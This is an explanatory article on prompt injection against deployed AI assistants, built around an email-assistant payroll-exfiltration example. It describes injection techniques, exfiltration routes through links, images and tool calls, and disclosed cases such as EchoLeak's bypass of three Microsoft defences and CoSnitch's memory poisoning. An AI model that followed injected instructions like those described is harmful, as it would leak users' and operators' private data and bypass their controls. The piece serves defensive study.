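# How malicious inputs make deployed AI models leak data or bypass controls, and human review of high-risk outputs

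## Deployed model endpoints, their inputs and what can leak

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. Deploying a model means running it on a server and letting people and other software send it requests. The *model endpoint* is the network address that receives the requests and returns the outputs, together with the software around it. The *developer* is the company that trained the model, the *operator* is the company or person that builds a product on it, and the *user* is whoever uses the product. The same firm can fill all three roles.

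An endpoint accepts text from people its operator doesn't know. Some of them write text designed to make the model disclose data it holds or can reach, or do what its operator has forbidden. Operators defend against this with automatic checks, and some also have a person approve or reject the answers and proposed actions that could do the most damage.

### One request, start to finish

For example, a company might give its staff an email assistant that reads the employee's inbox, searches the company's shared files and sends mail from the employee's address. The company is the operator and rents the model from a developer. An employee in accounts asks the assistant to reply to any supplier still waiting to hear about an invoice.

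The endpoint's software puts the *system prompt*, the operator's standing instructions, before her message and sends both to the model. Users usually cannot see these instructions, which here describe the assistant's job, list its tools and forbid sending internal files to outside addresses. The system prompt and her message form the start of the *context window*, the single sequence of text the model reads before answering.

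The model can only output text, so to open an inbox it writes a *tool call*, a request in a set format that names a tool and gives the details, and software performs the action. According to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, the software then appends the tool's response to the conversation as a new message, and the model runs again on the longer sequence. This repeats until the model produces a message that ends its turn. In this example, one call fetches the unread mail, which adds eleven emails to the context window. Another searches the shared files for the invoice numbers and adds three documents. Further calls send the replies, and the model then writes the employee a short summary. A model that carries out a task in several steps by calling tools is an *agent*.

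By then most of the context window is text that neither the company nor the employee wrote for the assistant. The summary is an answer and has no effect until somebody acts on it, whereas sending the replies is an action, and they have gone outside the company before she reads the summary.

### Who writes the context window

Model developers train their models to give some parts of the context window more weight than others. In OpenAI's scheme, the application assigns every message a role, which the model cannot change and which determines how much authority the message's instructions have. OpenAI reserves "system messages" for itself and puts the operator's instructions in "developer messages", so the operator's system prompt is a developer message in OpenAI's terms. The scheme applies to the email assistant as follows.

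| Part of the context window | Who can write to it | Authority under the *Model Spec* |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own rules | OpenAI | Highest |
| System prompt | The company's IT department | Below OpenAI's rules, above the user |
| User message | The employee, and the author of anything she pastes in | User level; none for quoted text |
| Emails | Anyone who knows her address | None |
| Shared files | Colleagues, and outsiders whose attachments someone saved | None |
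| Other tool results | The tool's maker, and the author of whatever it returns | None |
| The model's own earlier messages | The model | None |

"None" means that the model should treat any instructions in an email as information about the email, not that it should disregard the email. The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 makes the same distinction. Claude takes instructions from Anthropic, operators and users, roughly in that order of trust, though operators cannot override certain protections for users. It does not take instructions from documents, search results or tool results. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should note that they are there but not simply carry them out.

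This is hard to apply because users often want the assistant to follow instructions that other people wrote. For example, an employee may want it to act on a supplier's email that reads "please send the signed copy to our new office." In an OpenAI example, a user tells the assistant to follow the security procedures on an internal wiki page, where an intruder has added steps that switch off two-factor authentication. Ignoring every instruction in every document would protect against that page, but the assistant could no longer do the job. OpenAI therefore asks the model to judge each instruction. It should follow what the user clearly intended if the risk is low, ignore what has nothing to do with the task, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could cause serious side effects.

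A model trained to rank some instructions above others only tends to follow that ranking. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which operator and user instructions conflict. The company's small model GPT-5 Mini scored 0.83 out of 1, and a version with extra training on such conflicts scored 0.95. The training helped, but an access-control system in ordinary software that scored 0.95 would be considered broken. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data, because they only predict the next piece of text from everything before it.

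### The attacker who types and the attacker who plants

*Prompt injection* is input text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) classifies it by where the text comes from. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is a user who reads each answer and rewords the input to try to get things the operator or developer keeps from users. The input is a *jailbreak* if the attacker wants content that the developer trained or configured the model to refuse.

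In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker places text where another person's assistant will read it while working, and may never access the endpoint directly. The victim is usually the person using the assistant. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) lists ways to deliver the text. An attacker can put it on a web page and push the page up the search rankings, send it by email, or slip it into a snippet that the victim copies and pastes into the chat without reading closely. The text can be invisible on the page or embedded in an image, and it can be as short as an instruction to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. To reach the email assistant, an attacker needs only an email address.

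Early work on prompt injection dealt with attackers who type instructions into the model themselves, and later work turned to attackers who plant instructions in content the model reads. In May 2022 Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble reported the weakness to OpenAI as "command injection". That September Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, was asked to translate a sentence into French. The sentence told GPT-3 to output a taunt instead, and it did, even after Goodside added a warning about tricks to the prompt. The next day the software developer Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the name that stuck, prompt injection, after SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Two months later Perez and Ribeiro (2022), in *Ignore Previous Prompt*, studied two versions on GPT-3, goal hijacking,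 which turns the model to a different task, and prompt leaking, which makes it reveal its instructions. Both assume a malicious user. In February 2023 Greshake and colleagues introduced the indirect form, in which the instructions come from someone other than the user, and demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems.

An employee who tricks the assistant gains something only where its permissions are wider than hers, since she can already open her own inbox. A stranger who plants text in that inbox gains the use of everything she can reach. "Confused deputy" is security engineers' term for a program that misuses its privileges on behalf of someone with fewer, and David C thinks language models are "inherently confusable" deputies. He passes on a rule of thumb for designers that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under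 this rule, the email assistant could not search files or send email once a stranger's email was in its context window. That would stop the attack, but it would also stop the assistant from answering suppliers about their invoices, which is the task it was given.

Researchers usually measure attacks by the *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Even a low rate can leave a system exposed. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* points out that an attacker needs only one success, and that this takes about 1/*p* attempts on average if each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. At a success rate of one per cent, a user can expect to need about a hundred attempts. Someone who sends the same malicious email to a thousand employees with AI assistants can expect about ten successes.

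### What can leak

Some of the data at risk is in the model itself. Models memorise passages of their training text, which may include names, contact details or private code. Anyone who can query the endpoint can try to extract these passages, with no tools needed. This is a concern for the email assistant if the company has trained the model further on its own correspondence.

An endpoint can also leak hidden context, which includes the system prompt and any notes or documents that the operator puts in the context window without showing them to the user. In 2022, Willison expected start-ups to treat carefully written prompts as trade secrets, and showed that GPT-3 could be made to output one. *Extraction* means recovering hidden context or memorised training data by querying the model.

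A model can leak other users' data when users share a back-end resource, such as a store of past conversations or a search index that ignores file permissions. Sharing can also let an attack on one application spread to others. Greshake and colleagues warned that a model could write injected text into a memory that those applications also read.

For an agent, though, the largest store is usually the data its tools can reach. The payroll file is not in the context window when the accounts employee makes the request, but an injected instruction can make the model fetch it. *Exfiltration* is the transfer of private data to a party not entitled to it. A salary table is a correct answer if the head of personnel asks for it, but the same table is a leak if it goes to a supplier. A check that covers only the text of an output, and not its recipient, cannot distinguish these cases.

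### Leakage and control bypass

A leak occurs when someone gets information they should not have. A *control bypass* occurs when the system does something its operator or developer has forbidden. Perez and Ribeiro's prompt leaking is an early example of a leak, and their goal hijacking is an early example of a control bypass.

A data leak and a control bypass can each happen without the other. If an employee gets the email assistant to draft a threatening letter that its developer trained it to refuse, a control has failed but no data has leaked. If the file search runs with company-wide permissions, a junior employee who asks an innocent question about pay may receive the directors' salaries. In that case data has leaked even though the model followed its instructions.

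One email can also cause both a bypass and a leak. Suppose an attacker posing as a supplier sends a question about an invoice and adds, in white letters on a white background, an instruction to find the payroll file and mail it to an outside address. The employee sees only the question, but the model works from the extracted text, in which colour makes no difference. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (Breitinger, Gruber and colleagues, 2026) calls this mismatch a perception gap. When the employee asks the assistant to deal with her suppliers, the model fetches the email, and the hidden instruction enters the context window with the rest. If the model follows the instruction, it searches for the file and sends it, leaking the payroll data by bypassing the rule against sending internal files outside.

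### Guardrails, high-risk outputs and human review

A *runtime guardrail* is a check applied to an input, an output or an action while the system is in use. The company could screen incoming mail with a *classifier*, a model that sorts items into categories such as allow and block. It could also have its mail server refuse to send attachments to unknown addresses, regardless of the model's output. A check's *miss rate* is the share of dangerous items it lets through, and its *false-alarm rate* is the share of harmless items it flags.

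A *high-risk output* is an answer or proposed action whose release could cause serious or irreversible harm. The severity of that harm depends heavily on what the model is permitted to do. Breitinger and colleagues studied models that help police examiners search seized devices, where a suspect may have written much of what the model reads. Text planted on a device changed a reported conclusion, wrote content chosen by the attacker to the analyst's workstation and caused outgoing network traffic. They note that if the model lacks permission to write files or use the network, attackers can target only its conclusions.

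A wrong answer alone can lose the company money. Suppose the assistant relies on a forged email and tells the accounts employee that a supplier has changed banks, then gives her the new account number. That is a risky answer, and the harm occurs when she pays. Sending the payroll file to a stranger is a risky action, because the file can't be recovered once it is sent.

*Human review* is a person's decision to release, change or block an output or action before it takes effect. In the email assistant, it could be a window that shows the employee each outgoing message, with its recipient and attachments, and waits for her to press send. OpenAI wants its models to ask for confirmation when an instruction looks suspicious and the consequences could be serious. That helps, but the model that decides whether to ask is the same one the attacker is trying to steer. If the mail software opens the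 window before every message, review no longer depends on the model's judgement, but the employee has to check messages forty times a day. OpenAI warns that confirmations for trivial steps could teach users to approve everything automatically. The decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate is called *approval fatigue*.

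## Why models follow instructions hidden in their input

When the email assistant fetched the fake supplier's message, a hidden instruction in it could take effect as if the employee had given it. Programmers have a working fix for a similar fault in databases, but there is no equivalent fix for language models.

### Why the database fix does not carry over

A shop's website is vulnerable to SQL injection if it pastes whatever a visitor types in the search box into a line of SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a product name can change the command, and may be able to read or alter the whole database. The fix is the *parameterised query*, in which the program sends a command with a blank in it and supplies the visitor's text separately, as the value for the blank. The database then runs only the programmer's command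 and treats the visitor's text as a product name to search for, even if it contains SQL.

A language model reads instructions and data as one sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In December 2025, David C of the National Cyber Security Centre argued that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is therefore dangerous, because it leads engineers to expect a similar cure. He gives the example of a recruiter's tool that asks a model to score CVs. An applicant hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter's request and the applicant's line are then in the same sequence, and either can affect what the model writes next. David C thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised queries, which keep data separate from commands, prevent SQL injection.

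In OpenAI's scheme, the software marks where each message comes from, and a stranger who sends an email can't change the mark. Message roles may therefore look like parameterised queries, but the model receives the mark as more tokens, and only training makes it give less weight to instructions that follow a tool's mark. Unlike a parameterised query, that training may not work on text that nobody has seen before.

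Developers can't simply cut the email off from the model's decisions, because the assistant has to use a supplier's email to work out which invoice to look up and what to write back. A value in a database query affects only the result of the operation the programmer chose, whereas the email can also affect which operation the assistant chooses.

### Two injections on the email assistant

In one example of a direct injection, an employee who is about to leave the company wants the customer list sent to her private address, but the system prompt forbids sending internal files outside. She types a message claiming that the IT department has changed the rule. The software places her message after the system prompt, and the model uses both to produce its answer. If it refuses, she reads the refusal and tries another story. The model can't check her claim with the IT department. It has only the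 text, which labels the rule as the operator's and the claim as hers.

In the indirect case, the employee has done nothing wrong and the attacker gets no refusal to read. With the payroll example, the steps are these:

1. The employee asks for replies to the waiting suppliers, and the model outputs a call to fetch the unread mail. So far the context window holds only the operator's text, the employee's and the model's own.
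2. The software adds eleven emails to the context window, one of them the attacker's.
3. The model runs again on the longer sequence. It could now output a search for an invoice number or a search for the payroll file. Its training favours the first, and the attacker has worded the email to favour the second, perhaps by presenting the file as something the reply must include.
4. If the model outputs the search for the payroll file, the software carries it out, because the call has the right format and the assistant has permission to search. The file is now in the context window too.
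5. The model runs once more, on a sequence in which the assistant has already fetched the file, and outputs a call that sends it.

All the ordinary software here worked as intended. The failure happened in the third step, when the model selected one of two continuations and no rule outside the model constrained the selection.

An email can also mislead the assistant without giving it an instruction, as the forged notice of a supplier's new bank account did. Breitinger and colleagues treat this as a separate problem because a false claim can deceive people as well as models, whereas only a model will carry out an order it finds in the evidence. False claims don't always deceive models, though. Breitinger and colleagues cite a test by Thornton in which planted comments claiming that someone had already audited the code did not significantly change the verdicts of eight code-reviewing models.

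### What counts as a successful injection

Researchers have a formal account of all this, which Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, state in its now standard form. The context window is *C* = ⟨*s*, *u*, *d*⟩, where *s* is the system prompt, *u* the user's message and *d* the data, such as emails, web pages and tool results. The model should follow *s* and *u* and treat *d* as information. The attacker writes a text *x* and gets it into *u* (direct injection) or into one of the items in *d* (indirect injection). The model then produces a response *R*. A fixed test *J*(*R*, *O*) decides whether *R* achieves the attacker's objective *O* against the operator's rules or the user's intent. The attacker wants the *x* for which

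Pr[*J*(*R*, *O*) = true]

is as high as possible. It is a probability because the same input can produce different responses on different runs.

Researchers turn the definition into a test by pairing an intended task with an injected one. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents an automated attacker, describes the usual form. The user's task specifies the harmless work, and the injection task specifies the attacker's goal and a rule for deciding whether the attack achieved it. For the assistant, the user's task could be "answer the suppliers" and the injection task "get the payroll file to an outside address", and the rule would check the outgoing mail. Some benchmarks use a fixed rule like this because a language model acting as judge is vulnerable to the same injections as the agent.

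The count of successful injections also needs a baseline, because an assistant that sometimes attaches the wrong file can leak the payroll with no attacker involved, and those leaks shouldn't count. Breitinger and colleagues credit Liu and colleagues (2024) with formalizing the attack in a way that measures success against a no-attack baseline. One strict way to apply the idea is to run each case with and without the injected text, and count a success only when the clean run is safe and the injected run isn't.

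No test can cover every possible input, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows about 10²⁵⁰ different texts of fifty tokens. Any published attack success rate therefore describes only the attacks that the testers tried.

### Six ways to build an injection

Damianakis and Psounis's taxonomy, PIAtlas, sorts injections by how the attacker builds the text, rather than by what the attacker wants or how the text arrives. They hold the request fixed and identify six other parts of the text that an attacker can change to make the model comply. One attack can change several of them.

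A language model labelled 4,663 attack templates from thirteen benchmarks and 4,000 from LLMail-Inject, a competition in which people attacked a simulated email assistant and adapted to its defences. Its labels closely matched the first author's on a sample of 300. The last two columns give the share of templates that use each method.

| Method | What the attacker changes | Example on the email assistant | Benchmarks | Competition |
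|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The instruction itself | A plain order to forward a file | 99% | 99% |
| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Text laid out like a message from the operator | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | How legible the text is | The order in a cipher or another language | 5% | 69% |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | A claim that the finance director needs the file today | 29% | 67% |
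| Scenario framing | The situation | A claim that the assistant is in a test mode | 14% | 4% |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | A demand for a tool call and nothing else | 8% | 12% |

Structural spoofing most directly exploits the missing boundary between instructions and data. An attacker can imitate the formatting that marks the start of an operator's message or a tool's result, and this works to the extent that the model relies on the text's appearance to judge its source.

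The competitors disguised their text and faked its source far more often than the benchmarks do. Several benchmarks that researchers commonly use to evaluate defences for agents, including AgentDojo and InjecAgent, cover only two to four of the six methods, so a good score on one of them is evidence only about the methods it covers. The table counts attempts, so it doesn't show which methods are the most dangerous. Only about 2 per cent of the distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a second competition achieved their goal. Real attacks can also be simple. Damianakis and Psounis examined thirteen publicly disclosed incidents and found that every one used a plain instruction and none used more than three methods. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, the email presented its instructions as routine steps for the human recipient, which helped it get past a classifier that checked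 for instructions to an AI.

### The same leak in different words

Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, measured how much an attack's wording matters when the leak stays the same. Their agent had to summarise a web page while its context window also held a made-up secret and a policy against sending that secret anywhere except one trusted address. The agent took a single step, and its tools recorded what it tried to do without carrying it out. Rahman and Kim tested each attack with a clean page and a poisoned page, and counted a success only if the agent kept the secret with the clean page and leaked it with the poisoned one.

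The first tests used ten overt kinds of attack, including a direct order, an order hidden in a web page's code and a fake IT audit. OpenAI's GPT-4o, the most capable of the three models, leaked nothing in 200 trials. The smaller GPT-4o mini leaked data in 10 per cent of trials, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open-weight model, did so in 19.5 per cent.

The researchers then reworded one of the ten attacks. One version described the secret as a checksum that belonged at the end of the summary, another described it as a configuration value, and a third used an outside address that resembled the trusted one. GPT-4o leaked the secret in every trial of the checksum and configuration versions, and in 40 per cent of trials across eight wordings, including the original. In one trial of the address version, it wrote "Posting the page content to the trusted collector". Five of the six models in the study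 leaked far more often under the reworded attacks than under the overt ones.

The rewording might get around a refusal, or the model might never treat the request as a disclosure and carry it out as a step of its task. To decide between these explanations, Rahman and Kim removed the confidentiality policy and ran GPT-4o again. The overt attacks still succeeded 0 per cent of the time, although they should have started to succeed if the policy had been blocking them. The success rate of the reworded attacks rose from 31.9 to 38.1 per cent, a difference well within the variation between runs. Rahman and Kim conclude that the reworded attacks work because the model confuses instructions with data, not because they bypass its alignment.

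The experiment supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The operator's written policy did very little, but the experiment did not remove the model's training, and another of Rahman and Kim's results suggests that some trained caution was at work. When the page called the secret a credential, such as an API key, GPT-4o never leaked it, even with a template that otherwise succeeded every time. The model may well have learned to protect things that look like passwords, and the checksum wording may work partly because it doesn't trigger that caution. A policy can also work if it is broad enough. The leaks stopped when Rahman and Kim listed the forbidden behaviours and added that the agent must not transmit the secret "in any form". Without those three words, the leak rate was 48.8 per cent.

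Finding a wording that works takes some effort. Thirteen pages written from scratch, each built around a new excuse for including the secret, produced no leaks in a total of 130 trials. Some of the same excuses worked up to 60 per cent of the time when Rahman and Kim put them into a template that had already succeeded. An attacker who has one working page can therefore produce others with little effort.

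The study used old or small models, and GPT-4o dates from 2024. Its rates also depend heavily on exact wording, and two identical runs of the reworded set gave 51 and 64 leaks out of 160. When Rahman and Kim tried four of their pages on the ChatGPT product, it leaked nothing in 48 trials. They couldn't tell whether a different model, a filter or a stricter system prompt was responsible. The warning about method still applies to newer models, since a score of zero on ten overt attacks did not rule out a score of 100 per cent on an eleventh.

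### Results for the models of 2026

For this reason, evaluators now prefer *adaptive* attackers, who change their text in response to what the model does. Evaluators at the US standards institute NIST reached this conclusion from their early experiments on agents. *AutoPI* also recommends adaptive attackers and adds that a success rate means little without the number of attempts. Salbego (2026), in *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents*, describes an adaptive method from a study of 14 models that isolates one variable at a time.

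The security company Gray Swan ran a public competition in which people tried to hijack agents through planted text without the user noticing. Participants made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an automated version of this testing that Gray Swan also sells to developers. Gray Swan collected 85 recordings of agents working on coding and personal tasks, and in each one picked a place where an outsider could plausibly have planted text. An attacking model called Shade writes the injection, and the model under test continues from that point. The attack succeeds if the model does what the attacker wanted in its next turn. Shade was trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution when comparing models from different developers.

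In OpenAI's own tests, indirect prompt injection succeeds far more often than direct injection. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cites an August update to the system card, the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results. The update put the success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol at about 0.05 per cent for direct attacks and an average of 3.77 per cent for indirect ones. The pattern is much the same in the next generation. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99 per cent robustness to direct injection and 97.13 per cent to indirect, or failure rates of 0.01 and 2.87 per cent. The direct and indirect tests use different attacks, so the ratio between their results isn't exact. But a gap in this direction makes sense, because a model can learn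 to reject almost every attempt by a user to overrule the operator, while it has to act on some of what it finds in emails and web pages.

Anthropic's models have improved quickly on Gray Swan's benchmark. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 2.0 per cent of cases, down from 5.5 per cent for Opus 4.8. The rates for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were 2.6 and 2.8 per cent. When Opus 5 operated a web browser, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios. That is a strong result, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of the situations a browser agent meets, it would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3 per cent.

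New attack sets can also reveal weaknesses that older ones miss. The security company PromptArmor built its *FrontierBreach* benchmark from attack chains its own researchers discovered, and describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in this claim, but it is consistent with what happened to GPT-4o when the wording changed.

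### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At *p* = 1 per cent, this gives 10 per cent after ten attempts and 63 per cent after a hundred.

Published results for many attempts are well below the values the formula gives. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports Gray Swan's figures for that older model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The table compares them with two calculations.

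| Attempts | Formula, *p* = 4.7% | Published rate | If 63% of cases have *p* = 7.5% and the rest have *p* = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38.2% | 33.6% | 34.1% |
| 100 | 99.2% | 63% | 63.0% |

The formula predicts near-certain success after a hundred attempts, yet the attacks still failed in more than a third of cases. This is because 4.7 per cent is an average over cases that combine different tasks, attacker's goals and models, and some are easy to break while others hardly ever break. Attempts on the same case are therefore correlated, since a failure makes it more likely that the case is a hard one. The last column reproduces the published pattern by assuming only that 37 per cent of cases are immune and that the others all break equally easily. Other mixtures would fit the three numbers just as well, so this is an illustration and not a finding about Opus 4.5.

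Differences between cases always make the formula overestimate the average success rate over repeated attempts. Suppose one case has a success probability of zero and another of 10 per cent, for an average of 5 per cent. After two attempts the real average is half of 19 per cent, or 9.5 per cent, while the formula gives 9.75 per cent. The gap is tiny at two attempts but grows with more, because the second case approaches certain success while the first stays at zero.

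Claude Opus 4.6 is a more extreme example. VentureBeat reports from its system card that when the model operated a computer through its screen without extra safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 per cent by the 200th attempt. Under the formula, it would have reached that rate after eight attempts. The same model withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so even the starting rate depends on the setting as well as the model.

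An attacker can do better than the formula predicts by not repeating failures. Rahman and Kim wrote five checksum wordings, whose success rates on GPT-4o ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a mean of 52. Resending a wording that had failed would have achieved nothing. For an attacker who picks wordings at random and never reuses one, they put the chance of at least one success at 82 per cent after two wordings and 96 per cent after three, compared with 77 and 89 per cent from the formula.

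Correlation also matters when someone sends the same malicious email to a thousand employees. The earlier estimate of about ten successes is still right as an average, but if all thousand use the same assistant, the attacks will tend to succeed or fail together, and the sender may get no successes or several hundred. Anyone can rent many of the models these assistants use, so the sender can also improve the odds by testing different wordings in private and sending only one that works. The company's logs may then contain no earlier failed attempts that could have warned it.

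## How an injected instruction carries data out

An attacker who has taken over the email assistant still has to get the payroll data somewhere they can read it. That is easy here because the assistant can send mail. Many assistants can't, but researchers have still extracted data from them, often through functions that few people think of as sending data, such as displaying a picture.

### Three conditions for data theft

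Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

- The agent has access to private data.
- It reads untrusted content, which means any text or image an attacker could control.
- It can communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

The email assistant can search the inbox and shared files, read strangers' emails, and send mail. The theft depends on all three abilities, so removing any one stops it, even if the model follows every instruction it reads. But the assistant would then lose part of its intended function.

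The company could cut off the assistant's access to private data by blocking the shared files and all mail except the message it is answering. An injected order to send the payroll file would then fail, because the assistant couldn't open the file. But the assistant also couldn't check whether the company had paid an invoice, so it could do little more than acknowledge the supplier's message. A milder restriction would let it search only the invoice folder. That would protect the payroll file and keep most of the assistant's usefulness, though an attacker could still get other suppliers' prices.

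The company could remove the untrusted content by limiting the assistant to what the employee types and documents that staff wrote. Strangers could no longer give it instructions, but the employee would have to describe each supplier's question in her own words, because pasting in the email would bring the stranger's text back. Alternatively, the company could let the assistant read email only from known suppliers. An attacker would then have to break into a supplier's email account or get a file into the shared folders.

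To remove external communication, the company could have the assistant write drafts and leave the sending to the employee. It would also have to stop the assistant from opening web pages or showing outside images. An injected email might still make the assistant copy salaries into a draft, but they would stay inside the company unless she sent the draft without reading it. The drawback is that she has to handle every message herself. Letting the assistant reply automatically only to people who have written to it would not protect the salaries in the payroll example, because the attacker is one of those people and the assistant could put the salaries in its reply.

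Removing one of the three conditions prevents data theft but not other harm. An assistant that can't communicate externally can still delete mail on a stranger's instruction, or give the employee the forged bank details. The conditions also don't have to hold at the same time. Some assistants keep a memory across conversations, so one that reads a hostile web page on Monday may store an instruction and carry it out on Friday, when it has the inbox open. The company therefore has to check for the three conditions across everything that shares a memory.

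Willison worries most about people who assemble agents from separate parts. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, lets users combine tools from many makers, and tools that are safe individually can meet the three conditions together. A single tool can also meet all three. GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, published a tool that could read private projects, read public bug reports, which anyone can file, and propose code changes. An instruction in a bug report could therefore make an agent copy private material into a proposal that outsiders could read.

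### Outbound routes

Several of the ways to carry data out use web addresses. The owner of a web server can see every address requested from it, including whatever comes after the server's name. An attacker can therefore inject an instruction for the model to write an address that begins with the name of the attacker's server and ends with a password. The attacker receives the password when a person, an app or the model's own browsing tool opens the address, even if no page exists there. An address can hold a password or the text of an email, but not a whole archive.

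| Route | What the model produces | Does the victim have to click? | What closes the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link | An answer with the data in a link's address | Yes | Removing links to outside sites from answers |
| Image | An answer with the data in an image's address | No, the app loads the image when it shows the answer | Loading images only from approved servers |
| Web request | A call to a tool that opens web pages | No | Opening only approved addresses, or ones the user typed |
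| Code | A program that contacts a server | No | Running code without network access |
| Message | A call that sends an email or chat message | No, unless a person approves each message | Approved recipients, or approval of each message |
| Shared or public place | A comment, file or code change that outsiders can read | No | Blocking public writes once the agent has read private data |

Closing the web-request route makes an agent much less useful for online research, which consists mostly of following links, because the agent can then open only approved addresses. A setting may also cover less than its name suggests. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a theft through Rovo, an AI agent from the software company Atlassian. The theft bypassed an organisation's controls on web search and sent tickets from Jira, Atlassian's task tracker, and documents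 from Confluence, Atlassian's wiki product, to the attacker's logs.

Researchers call an attack *zero-click* if the victim does nothing beyond using the assistant normally, and *one-click* if the victim must also open a link. In some one-click attacks, opening a link in the assistant's answer sends the data out. In others, the link opens the assistant with the attacker's instruction already filled in.

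Companies disagree about how much safety a required click provides. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes how the security company Varonis stole emails, meeting details and login codes from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, with a single click on a link. Varonis called the flaw critical. Microsoft scored it 6.5, or medium, citing the required click, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails* (2026). Varonis's rating is more convincing if the link looks legitimate, since even a careful employee then has little reason to hesitate.

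### EchoLeak

The best-documented zero-click case is EchoLeak, which Aim Security found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in January 2025. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the attack step by step. Copilot could read an employee's mail and any file she could open. It couldn't send email on its own, so the attack sent data out through the answer displayed on her screen.

The attack starts with an email to the employee. Nothing happens until she asks Copilot a question that makes it retrieve that email along with internal material. The email's instructions then tell Copilot to put the most sensitive details it has into a web address in its answer and not to mention the email. Copilot complies, so at most she sees what looks like a broken link or image.

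Microsoft had three defences against this, and the researchers got past each one. The email's routine wording got it past the first, a classifier that looked for injected instructions. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers, but only links written in the usual way, with the address directly after the text. Copilot used another notation, which puts the address at the end of the answer. The user still had to click the link, so the researchers had Copilot write the address as an image, which the app tries to load as soon as it displays the answer.

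The third defence blocked that attempt because the app loaded images only from servers on an approved list. But one approved server belonged to Microsoft Teams and offered a preview service that fetched any address passed to it. The researchers routed the image request through this service, and Microsoft's server forwarded the data to theirs.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers in May 2025, and customers didn't have to do anything. The details became public on 11 June, with no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside research. Willison lists similar findings in fourteen products and features between April 2023 and February 2025, starting with ChatGPT. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the channel that carried the data out. Given these earlier findings and the lack of any known theft, Reddy and Gujral overstate the case when they call EchoLeak the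 first known instance of an attacker using prompt injection to take data from an AI product in real use.

### The attacks of July and August 2026

In July 2026, the security company Manifold Security showed that it could take over Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, without writing any instructions for it. Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security* that the assistant starts any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it did not check that a person had made the click. Another browser extension could forge a click with six lines of code and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. A filter for malicious text would not have caught this, because the instructions were Anthropic's own. Manifold rated the flaw as high severity, and as critical for users who let Claude act without asking, because Claude then reads the data silently. An attacker would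 still need a way to collect what Claude had read.

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), disclosed on 18 August, describes a one-click attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. The victim clicks a link to Copilot's real website. The link contains the attacker's request and an undocumented setting that makes Copilot run the request as soon as the page loads. Copilot can then search any accounts the victim has connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive or a calendar. In one test it found a password in a recent email. The request tells Copilot to put the results in a web address and summarise the page there. When Copilot fetches that page, it sends the data to the attacker. On the network, this fetch looks the same as any other that Copilot makes.

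The attacker's request reached the model as if the user had typed it. Training a model to ignore instructions in emails and web pages would not help against this, because the model is supposed to take instructions from the user's message.

Varonis also used a web page to plant an instruction in Copilot's long-term memory. The victim only had to ask Copilot to summarize the page. The instruction then applied to every later conversation, even if the victim changed their password, until they found it in the settings and deleted it.

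Varonis reported these flaws in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches about eight months later, on the day of publication. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. A United Nations University (UNU) article rates CoSnitch's severity at 8.8 out of 10, well above Microsoft's score for SearchLeak, although both attacks need one click.

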